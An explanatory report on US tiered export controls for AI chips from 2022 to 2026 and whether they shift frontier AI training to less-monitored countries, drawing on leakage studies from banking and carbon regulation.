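# Do tiered controls on AI computing power push risky development to less monitored places?

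## What tiered compute access is and what would count as leakage

A tiered access regime for computing power is a set of rules that gives groups of countries or companies different access to AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The United States has had one since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and has rewritten them several times. The closest US allies have bought chips with few obstacles throughout, while China and the other countries under a US arms embargo have had access to weaker chips or to none. Access for the many states in between has changed with the rules. They have sometimes needed a licence, for a few months they faced the prospect of a national cap, and often they have faced no barrier.

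The declared purpose of tiered compute controls is national security, but they also affect where companies carry out frontier training, which means training a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Oversight of that work varies by place in the legal duties developers have, how much outsiders test their models, and what the government knows about them. Ranking countries might keep frontier training where oversight is strong. It might also drive some of it to places where oversight is weak, which would undercut a goal that many supporters of the controls share.

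### Why the rules control chips

Building an AI model takes skilled people, data, code and compute (the processing capacity used to train and run the model). People can move to another country, and data and code can be sent there in seconds. Compute on the scale of a leading model is harder to move or hide because it consists of many thousands of expensive chips, from a handful of suppliers, in buildings with a very large power supply.

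The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) concluded that export controls could apply to both the advanced chips used to train AI models and the weights that training produces. It bases this on how training works. An algorithm feeds large quantities of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Model designs and supporting code are often public, but the finished weights are the valuable part, and producing the best ones takes large clusters of advanced chips.

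US export controls cover these chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The version of the rule for advanced chips still applies to every destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

US rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with longer and shorter numbers on one scale. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the common server version of its H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, but the export formula excludes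 it. Without sparsity, the figure is half as large, about 989, which multiplied by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold in the rule now in force, 12,000,000 TPP, therefore equals about 760 H100s, and a threshold in the 2025 Framework, 26,900,000 TPP, equals about 1,700.

### How the ranking developed

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. It aimed to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI for weapons modelling, military planning and surveillance. The ranking at that point was crude, mainly separating China from nearly every other country.

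The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the next revision on 17 October 2023, presenting it as reinforcement of the 2022 controls. The revision extended the licence requirement to exports to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also introduced a headquarters test, which required a licence for deliveries anywhere in the world to a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) attributes these changes to US officials' fear that Chinese institutions were renting chips from overseas cloud services, or using shell companies to build data centres in countries that could still import. A middle tier of countries therefore exists largely because officials already suspected leakage from the first rule.

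Licensing the middle rank one deal at a time was slow. G42, an Emirati technology company, got Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it divested from Chinese firms, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and partnered with Microsoft. To make the process more standard, BIS began letting data centres apply in 2024 for "validated end user" status, a standing authorisation that replaces individual licences in return for security commitments.

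### The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration turned this patchwork into an explicit scheme. The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS released on 13 January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for three tiers of countries.

Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, kept essentially unrestricted access. A bottom tier of adversaries, including China, stayed blocked. Nearly every other country was in the middle tier, including India and some NATO members. Each middle-tier country was limited to around 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or about 790 million TPP, the unit used in the rule. A government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement with Washington.

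Companies could avoid the caps by becoming validated end users, on terms that depended on where they were headquartered. As the Carnegie Endowment describes them, the "universal" version suited the big American cloud companies. A holder could build in most middle-tier countries without further licences, provided it kept at least half of its total computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. The "national" version was open to companies headquartered in the middle tier, such as G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains how purchases were counted. Chips that an ordinary company bought under licence counted against the host country's allocation. Once the company gained national status, it received its own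 allocation, and its later purchases no longer counted against the country's.

Small buyers could also obtain chips outside the caps. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists three new licence exceptions in the rule. One let a single recipient outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national cap. That is enough for a university or a mid-sized firm but far too little for frontier training.

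The Framework controlled model weights as well as chips. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models were exempt. No model that existed in January 2025 met the threshold, which would have risen as open-weight models improved. Without some control of this kind, a company could train a model in an approved place and then send its weights anywhere.

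BIS wanted large training clusters "built in destinations that pose comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse." This criterion is related to oversight but isn't the same, since a country may guard its chips well against theft and still require almost nothing of the people who train models on them.

The US never enforced the country caps. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework, after protests from industry and allied governments. Formal repeal came only in November 2026. Because the caps never blocked a purchase, they could have caused leakage only by changing companies' plans in the months when companies expected them to take effect. Older controls still bound companies in 2025, and Morrison Foerster reports that companies were unsure which parts of the Framework still counted as guidance.

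### January 2026: some sales to China reopen

A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then loosened controls on some chip exports from the United States to China or Macau. From 15 January 2026, it replaced BIS's "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse unless they find a strong reason not to, with case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. It includes a bandwidth limit because TPP doesn't measure memory, which often determines how fast a chip can run a large model.

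These exports must meet strict conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and the recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies with Chinese parents that want chips outside China. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. A policy like this encourages Chinese companies to shift their lawful purchases back towards China.

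### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Remote access means using chips over a network, usually by renting them, without possessing them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal gap that allowed it to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS held that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export. BIS repeated the position in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully use the same chip in a data centre in a third country.

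The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap. (The rule, RIN 0694-AK50, uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology.) It mostly keeps the earlier view of cloud services and regulates the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This applies wherever the data centre is. The bureau reviews applications case by case, and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

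The threshold applies to a single site or to "linked" sites, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator could keep its sites separate and serve Chinese customers from each at just under 760 H100s, but those customers could not easily combine the sites for one large training run without making them linked. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese customer above the threshold. Data centres that had such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

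Data centres in the United States appear to fall outside this control because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries.

The second part of the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes the official reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means moving chips to a buyer or country other than the declared one. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can add countries to the list and has warned that it may downgrade a country that tolerates evasion, so a country's rank now depends partly on its government's conduct.

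With the Framework gone, the ranking for direct purchases looks like this. The data-centre licence applies on top of every row.

| Destination or buyer | Rule for advanced chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including close allies | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand | Licence, except for buyers with a US parent |
| Other countries of concern under the 2023 controls, such as the United Arab Emirates | Licence |
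| China and Macau | Licence; case-by-case review up to the level of the H200, presumption of denial above it |
| Companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country, buying elsewhere | Licence; presumption of denial |

### Bills in Congress

Congress is separately considering the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items directly instead of having to act through chip shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519. After the House vote, the measure was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and it has not become law.

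Similar language may instead pass as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip measures that colleagues want in that bill, according to a Politico report excerpted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also contains a provision on remote access. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of chips abroad, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. None of the three had passed as of 4 December.

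### What can move

If a rule cuts a developer off from the chips it wanted, the chips, the workload, or the developer can move. A trader can declare a buyer in one country and send the servers on to another, which is smuggling when it breaks the law. The developer can rent capacity abroad, send its data there, and bring the trained weights home. It can also move its researchers or its parent company to a country with better access.

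Each kind of rule covers only some of this movement. A licence requirement for shipments to China does not cover Chinese workloads in Malaysia, which is why BIS added the data-centre threshold. The headquarters test covers a company's foreign subsidiaries, but not a firm that actually moves its parent company to another country. A developer may also switch to Chinese-made chips without moving anything across a border, and so continue training in a form that the US rule does not control.

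Tiered controls can have three global effects. In *concentration*, frontier training gathers where oversight is strong. In *scattering*, it shifts to places where oversight is weak. In *less development*, developers fail to replace the compute access they lost, so some training never happens. These effects can occur together, since a rule may stop one laboratory's project and send another's abroad. A useful summary figure is the well-monitored share, which is frontier training compute in places with strong oversight divided by all frontier training compute. Concentration raises this share, scattering lowers it, and less development can do either, depending on where the lost training would have taken place.

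### Defining leakage

Leakage is restricted activity that continues in a place or form the rule does not cover. It can be legal. Before November 2026, a Chinese company renting chips in a third country broke no US export rule, but its training there was still leakage from the controls on shipments. A licensed sale of H200s to China is not leakage, because the rule allows it. A Malaysian bank buying chips for its own use is not leakage either.

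To compare cases one needs a rate:

*leakage rate = compute regained through leakage ÷ compute the rule denied*

If a rule denies developers 100,000 H100s' worth of compute and they recover 40,000 H100s' worth through rental, smuggling and substitution, the leakage rate is 40 percent. The recovered compute is hard to measure because people hide some of it. The denied compute is harder still to estimate because it depends on how many chips the developers would have bought without the rule. Even a careful count of smuggled chips is therefore not enough to calculate the leakage rate.

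Nor does a leakage rate settle what happens to oversight. Take a made-up world with 100 units of frontier training compute, 70 of them under strong oversight. A rule denies 10 units to developers in weakly overseen places, and they regain 4 in other weakly overseen places. The total is now 94, and the well-monitored share rises from 70 percent to about 74. Now suppose instead that the 10 denied units were in a strongly overseen country, where foreign developers had been renting them, and that those developers regain 4 units somewhere with weak oversight. The leakage rate is again 40 percent, but the share falls to about 64 percent. Even with no leakage at all it would have fallen, to 67. (In practice another buyer might take the denied chips, which would soften or strengthen the effect according to where that buyer is.)

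The starting point matters just as much in the real case. If the 2022 controls led a Chinese laboratory to train in Malaysia instead of at home, oversight fell only if Malaysia monitors such work less than China does. The November 2026 rule may push work out of rented data centres and back to China. Both moves could count as leakage, but one could reduce oversight while the other increases it.

### What would show that a rule caused it

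Finding a Chinese developer's workload in a foreign data centre does not prove that it is there because of a US rule. The country may offer cheap land and electricity or quick permits, and demand for compute has grown in most of the world. To measure the rule's effect, researchers have to compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

As a first approximation, a rule is a plausible cause of renting abroad if such renting jumps soon after the rule blocks direct purchases, and did not rise in earlier periods when demand was growing just as fast. But companies stock up before a deadline and sign leases when they hear that a rule is coming, so part of the effect can appear before the rule starts. A simple before-and-after comparison will then understate the effect.

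A comparison group is better evidence, and the November 2026 rule creates one. In Malaysia, for example, buyers with a US parent do not need the new licence and other buyers do, although both face the same electricity prices and planning offices. If orders from the second group drop there and reappear in a neighbouring country without a licence requirement, while orders from US-owned buyers hold steady, local costs cannot easily explain the difference. A cluster of rental contracts just below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, at sites that their operators have carefully kept unlinked, would also be hard to explain except as a response to the rule.

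Unlike statistics, a contract, an internal message or court testimony may show that a company chose a location because of the controls. This is strong evidence about that one decision, but it doesn't reliably show how much compute moved overall, because known cases probably differ from hidden ones.

To conclude that a rule sent risky development to less monitored places, one needs all of this, plus evidence that oversight is weaker where the work went than where it would otherwise have happened. That evidence has to come from comparing what each government requires of developers and what it knows about their work, because chip counts and shipping records don't measure oversight.

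## What economic and policy models predict

An AI developer that cannot legally buy the chips it wants can rent them in another country, buy smuggled ones, use domestically made chips, or do without. In the basic economic model of leakage, the developer estimates what a usable unit of compute would cost by each route and starts with the cheapest. Costs rise as it buys more, because spare rental capacity runs out and a bigger smuggling operation needs more middlemen. A large developer therefore tends to use several routes at once, until the next unit costs about the same from each. It stops buying when another unit would cost more than it is worth.

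### What each route costs

Renting chips is usually the closest substitute for buying them, because the chips are the same and already installed. The developer pays the going rent, plus the cost of moving its data and protecting its secrets on another company's machines. Until November 2026, US export rules did not forbid such rentals, so enforcement added little to the price and the main constraint was how much capacity third countries had. According to a 2026 commentary in Lawfare, scrapping the AI Diffusion Framework helped leading Chinese companies reach billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips through the cloud. The model predicts this because the Framework would have capped the supply of chips in most of the countries where those companies could rent.

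Developers who rent chips also risk losing access to them, which those who own chips do not. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. They count this as an advantage for regulators. The risk to developers is greater on long projects, because a company that loses its machines halfway through a training run has to find others before it can finish.

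The cost of smuggled chips to buyers depends heavily on enforcement. Suppose, with invented prices, that a chip costs 100 on the open market and 150 from a smuggler, and that officials seize one shipment in ten, with the buyer bearing the loss. Each chip that arrives then costs the buyer 150 ÷ 0.9, or about 167. If officials seize one in three, the cost rises to 225. Enforcement therefore acts like a tax, and it can price out many buyers even if most shipments get through.

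Closing one route to restricted chips makes the others more attractive. BIS's original 2022 rule allowed chips that fell just outside its limits. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the October 2023 revision seems to have covered the relevant chips, and widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention.

Domestic chips cost more when a country's factories lack good machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from the Western export controls of the Cold War, cites reports that US controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and with low yields, meaning that many of the chips they make do not work. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses, comparing goods under the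 rule with goods that narrowly escaped it. Affected Chinese firms sharply cut their imports of the controlled products but raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent. An increase in patents does not mean that a country can make a competitive AI chip, and many of the goods in the study were presumably easier to copy. Still, the result suggests that controls can make domestic production cheaper in later years.

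A developer that loses compute does not lose capability in equal proportion, because it can train a smaller model or get more out of the chips it already has. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, think that restrictions could encourage research into more efficient algorithms, though they add that developers already have very strong reasons to pursue it. A developer can also start from an open-weight model that another laboratory trained. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of decisions to release or withhold AI models, argues that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has.

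Leakage also changes over the life of a rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists stockpiling first among Chinese firms' responses, ahead of cloud workarounds and faster domestic innovation. A developer that has stockpiled chips has little need to rent computing power or smuggle in more chips, so measured leakage may be low in the first months. After that, rental can grow quickly if foreign capacity exists, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

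### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A rule denies 100 units of compute to developers in weakly monitored places. They regain 30 by renting in other weakly monitored places and 10 by smuggling. They also use 20 units of domestic chips, but 8 of these would have existed anyway, because their government was already building a chip industry. Well-monitored places have 500 units throughout.

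| Units of frontier training compute | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the rule blocks | 100 | 0 |
| Rented abroad | 0 | 30 |
| Smuggled | 0 | 10 |
| Domestic chips | 8 | 20 |
| Total in weakly monitored places | 108 | 60 |
| Total in well-monitored places | 500 | 500 |
| Well-monitored share | 82% | 89% |

Dividing all 60 substitute units by the 100 denied gives gross leakage of 60 percent. Excluding the 8 units that would have existed anyway gives 52 percent, which is the leakage the rule caused. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), a formal model of how economic pressure works through a target country's internal politics, cites Baldwin's reason for this kind of comparison, that targets almost never comply in full. In practice, the rented units may need the same correction.

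In this example, the well-monitored share of compute rises even though more than half of the denied compute comes back through leakage. The denied developers were already under weak oversight, so any leakage below 100 percent leaves less compute under weak oversight than before. Leakage still limits the increase, since the well-monitored share reaches 89 percent rather than the 98 percent it would have reached without leakage.

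A small shift among developers whom the rule was never meant to affect could undo this gain. If 40 of the 500 well-monitored units (8 percent) moved to places with weak oversight, the share would fall back to 82 percent. How controls affect this larger group may therefore matter more than exactly how many chips smugglers deliver.

The share also counts all weakly monitored units equally. Smuggled compute rises from zero to 10 units in the example, and these may be the hardest units for any government to find. A high share also doesn't rule out a dangerous project, because a single laboratory that gathered most of the remaining 60 units might have enough to train a very capable model.

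### Why chips differ from carbon and bank loans

Economists have measured leakage in climate and banking policy. A steelmaker facing a carbon tax can move production to a country without one and burn coal there, outside the taxing government's control. A borrower whose bank faces strict rules can often get the same money from a lender the regulator doesn't cover. AI chips are different because few companies can make them and US law can attach conditions that still apply when a chip is abroad.

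Sastry and colleagues compare the chip supply chain with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls civilian goods that can also be used in weapons, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. Controls on AI chips would also target a small share of chips, since they estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

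This concentration changes how leakage affects the world total. A foreign coal plant can add emissions that replace those a tax prevented. But rented and smuggled Nvidia chips come from the same limited production as everyone else's. When factories are running at full capacity, each chip that reaches a restricted buyer leaves one fewer for other customers. Only the domestic route adds supply that the US does not control.

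US export rules also have unusual legal reach. They can require a new licence when the first foreign buyer resells a chip or passes it to another company in the same country, whereas a carbon tax gives a government no comparable power over a factory abroad. In June 2026 the government applied this kind of control to AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a letter required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person worldwide. Lawfare notes that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, which in effect forced Anthropic to shut the model off everywhere. The government withdrew the controls less than three weeks later.

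Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the controls assume officials can check how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop restricted companies from getting equivalent compute in the cloud. The controls give officials legal authority over chips, but not the ability to do any of these things. A chip that measured and reported its own use would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years for it to become widespread.

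### Thresholds, split workloads and new supply chains

Any rule with a threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. Egan and Heim cite American banking, where banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day and some customers split up their payments to avoid this, a practice known as structuring. Banks largely ignored the reporting law for its first decade or so. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, both reports and evasion by customers rose sharply. A compute customer could similarly split purchases among several providers, each of which would see only its own share.

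Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think that splitting a training run among providers to stay below a compute threshold is harder for the largest models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the training compute of the last. If a threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next run among more than ten providers, and few providers can supply even one share of that size. Similarly, under the US rule of November 2026, a project with 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 unlinked sites to stay below the site threshold.

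Technical progress has weakened this protection but not removed it. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralised training technically infeasible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers can now split large runs across sites, but at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

In the long run, restricted countries can try to build a supply chain that uses no American technology. Sastry and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, but denying chips strengthens the incentive to try, and if these countries succeeded, the US would lose its means of controlling compute. Park (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model of sanctions on choke points, the steps in a supply chain that a few firms dominate. In the model, a sanction lets less productive firms enter the market. Unless nearly all firms, old and new,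 cooperate with it, the sanction fails and benefits foreign firms at the expense of domestic ones. For chips, this makes the cooperation of Dutch and Japanese equipment makers as important as Nvidia's.

A control that only partly works may also hurt the economy of the country that imposes it. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) models policies that reduce a foreign industry's productivity. It finds that partial damage to foreign semiconductor production would lower US real income, while comprehensive damage would raise it. The model is about trade and does not include security or AI oversight, but its result is a reason to doubt that a partly effective control will keep its political support for long.

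### The regulatory-flight argument

Rules can also drive away developers who could have complied. Sastry and colleagues call this regulatory flight, in which activities move to less regulated jurisdictions. They give two examples: US chip controls encourage other countries to build a supply chain without American inputs, and customers may prefer the cloud providers least able to monitor them. They leave open for research which measures flight would undermine most and how governments could reduce it.

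Egan and Heim propose that US cloud providers verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute and report high-risk ones to the government. They warn that if the United States did this alone, customers who place a high value on privacy might move to countries with looser rules, and the US lead in computing could erode over time. They also oppose a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. They expect that Chinese customers would put their effort into domestic capacity or find access elsewhere, and that American providers would no longer see how much compute they used.

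Heim and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument that strict controls push risky AI development elsewhere. Moving a workload could be fairly easy, because the big providers already have data centres in many countries and customers can use them from anywhere. The customers with the most to hide also gain the most by leaving, so a strict country acting alone would tend to push out the malicious actors and high-risk projects it most wanted to watch. Some governments might even compete for this business with light regulation, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

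If this is right, the well-monitored share can stay high while risk moves to less monitored places. In the worked example, if 10 units left the well-monitored group, the share would fall by less than two percentage points, but those 10 might include the project that most needed oversight.

The argument is plausible, but these papers don't measure how much activity would move. Heim and colleagues call for research on the elasticity of the compute market, meaning how strongly customers respond when one location becomes more costly or burdensome. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan worked on all three papers, so the papers are closer to one line of thought than to three independent findings. Moving is probably easiest for developers below the frontier, because a small company can change cloud providers much more easily than a frontier developer can find tens of thousands of chips, and the electricity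 to run them, in a new country.

Recent formal models do little to settle whether tiered compute controls push risky development elsewhere. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game between a regulator, a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist company that adapts it. The regulator sets minimum safety levels, and the two companies then decide how much to invest. A weak rule that covers only one of the companies can make the final product less safe than having no rule, while a well-targeted rule can make it safer and leave both companies better off. However, the game has only one regulator, and the companies cannot move outside its jurisdiction. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which uses language models as players in a regulation game, leaves company relocation and competition between regulators for future work.

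*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions displace AI activity instead of preventing it. It cites a smuggling network that US prosecutors broke up, but that case is as consistent with a leakage rate of 5 percent as with one of 60 percent.

The US chip tiers mostly deny compute rather than impose duties on those who use it. The developers they displace were often outside strong oversight already, as in the worked example, so little oversight is lost when they move. A duty to identify oneself and report, by contrast, falls on developers who are well monitored, and if they leave, the share of development that is well monitored drops. The flight argument is therefore a stronger objection to unilateral cloud monitoring than to the ban on selling top chips to China. Restrictions on renting compute fall in between, because their effect depends on who owned the data centre the customer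 left and what that owner could see.

### The argument that strict rules spread

According to a long-standing argument, one country's rules can spread abroad rather than push development there. A company that needs access to a large market may adopt that market's rules everywhere, because running two versions of its business costs more than complying once. Smaller countries may then align their own laws with those rules. Egan and Heim quote an Australian government paper, according to which Australia's ability to benefit from AI will depend on how consistent its rules are with those overseas. They also estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough in their view for a large training run, and that leading US technology companies own most of them. American rules for cloud providers would therefore reach well beyond the United States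 even if no other government copied them.

Scarce chips could provide more leverage than market size. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt agreed oversight standards. They model it on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk losing easy access to the American banking system. Under a similar arrangement for chips, a frontier developer would gain nothing by moving to a country with weak oversight, because it could not get the chips it needs there.

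In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a system that would allow only developers who accept oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. He pairs this with an international agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gain access to a technology by accepting limits on its use.

A government deciding whether to join such a club would weigh the burden of oversight against the advantage of American chips over the next best alternative. While that alternative is poor, even demanding conditions may be worth accepting. The same conditions become harder to impose as Chinese chips improve, or as a country comes to doubt that Washington will keep its commitments.

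*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that gains influence by threatening to cut off trade or finance. Other countries respond by reducing their dependence, which can leave the world economy inefficiently divided. The dominant country can do better by committing to limit its coercion, because this persuades others to stay in its network. US compute policy has a poor record of such commitment. The US announced country caps in January 2025 and dropped them within four months, and it imposed and withdrew controls on AI models within a few weeks in 2026.

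In an earlier version of the same work, Clayton and colleagues add that a country's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of an input's entire supply. They conclude that modest diversification could give countries much of the security they want. For chips, this implies that American leverage could shrink faster than America's share of the market. A Chinese supplier with a small share of sales to third countries might give their governments a credible alternative, allowing them to refuse American conditions.

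The United States has not yet tried the bargain in the club argument. Its rules have set conditions to prevent chips from being diverted, but none has tied access to whether a country makes developers test their models or report dangerous capabilities. The tiers may therefore spread American standards for guarding chips but not oversight of what developers train.

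## How much activity moved when other industries were regulated unevenly

Governments have long regulated banks, carbon emissions and factory pollution unevenly, and economists have measured how much activity moved as a result. Trade records give some idea of how well older export controls worked. How well these cases apply to AI compute depends on how easily the activity can move, whether it needs one input that a government controls, how much a firm gains by moving, and whether the regulator can follow it abroad.

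### Banks

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate capital requirement for each bank, which was the minimum amount of its own funds the bank had to hold against losses. The requirements ranged from 8 to 23 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. They applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches in Britain, which are legally part of the parent company. The branches followed their home regulators' requirements, typically 8 percent. A company that could no longer borrow from a bank under the British requirements could try a foreign bank's branch in the same city.

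Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this gap to measure leakage, with data on 104 regulated banks and 173 branches. They matched each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries, then isolated how much changes in capital requirements altered those banks' lending. The changes in requirements worked somewhat like an experiment because the authority had looked mainly at how a bank was organised and how it reported, and much less at its lending. When tighter requirements cut the regulated banks' lending growth by 1 percentage point, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3 points within a year.

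The branches were much smaller, however. An average branch lent £0.63 billion a quarter and an average regulated bank £9.5 billion. Adjusting for size and number gives the leakage rate:

*3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33*

Branches therefore replaced about a third of the lending that the rule removed. Aiyar and colleagues think the total share replaced was probably higher, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds.

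Renting chips abroad resembles borrowing from a branch because the supplier is already in business and the customer doesn't have to move. In the figures above, the branches together lent only about a ninth as much as the regulated banks, so even a small unregulated sector can absorb a lot of business if it can grow quickly. But a bank can expand its lending by borrowing more, whereas a data centre can grow only by buying scarce chips.

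Aiyar and colleagues also mention early results for banking groups that had both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch in Britain. These groups appeared to shift loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and by more than unrelated banks did. A cloud company with data centres under both stricter and looser rules could presumably move its customers just as easily.

Bank regulators later agreed on a remedy in Basel III, the international bank standards drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis. When a bank lends abroad, its home regulator applies the host country's cyclical capital requirement to those loans. The US is attempting something similar with its chip rules, without waiting for other governments to agree. It attaches conditions to the hardware and considers the customer's ultimate parent company.

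Lending also moves between countries. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked bank claims from 26 source countries on 120 recipient countries from 1996 to 2007 and compared them with surveys of each country's bank rules. Claims grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year. Where capital rules were one standard deviation stricter, outflows from source countries grew about 1 percentage point faster and inflows to recipient countries grew about 0.8 points slower. Temesvary (2023), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, similarly found that American banks were more likely to enter markets with laxer capital and disclosure requirements.

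These results show the direction in which lending moved but not the leakage rate, because neither study compares the lending that moved with the lending that a particular rule prevented. Governments may also change their rules in response to capital flows. Houston and colleagues used several statistical methods to reduce this problem but accept that it is hard to eliminate.

They also found that light regulation attracted much more money when the recipient had an advanced economy, strong property rights and strong protection for creditors. A large training cluster also needs reliable power, enforceable contracts and confidence that nobody will seize the machines. If AI developers behave like banks, most of the work that moves will go to well-run countries with light rules, and few developers will choose a place with no functioning state. The governments of those well-run countries could probably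 introduce oversight if they wanted to.

### Carbon markets

Carbon leakage is the most studied case. Economists define the leakage rate as the rise in emissions outside the regulated area divided by the cut inside it. Most published rates come from models of the world economy. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. The estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. The mean fell to 6 percent with a border adjustment, which taxes imports on their carbon content.

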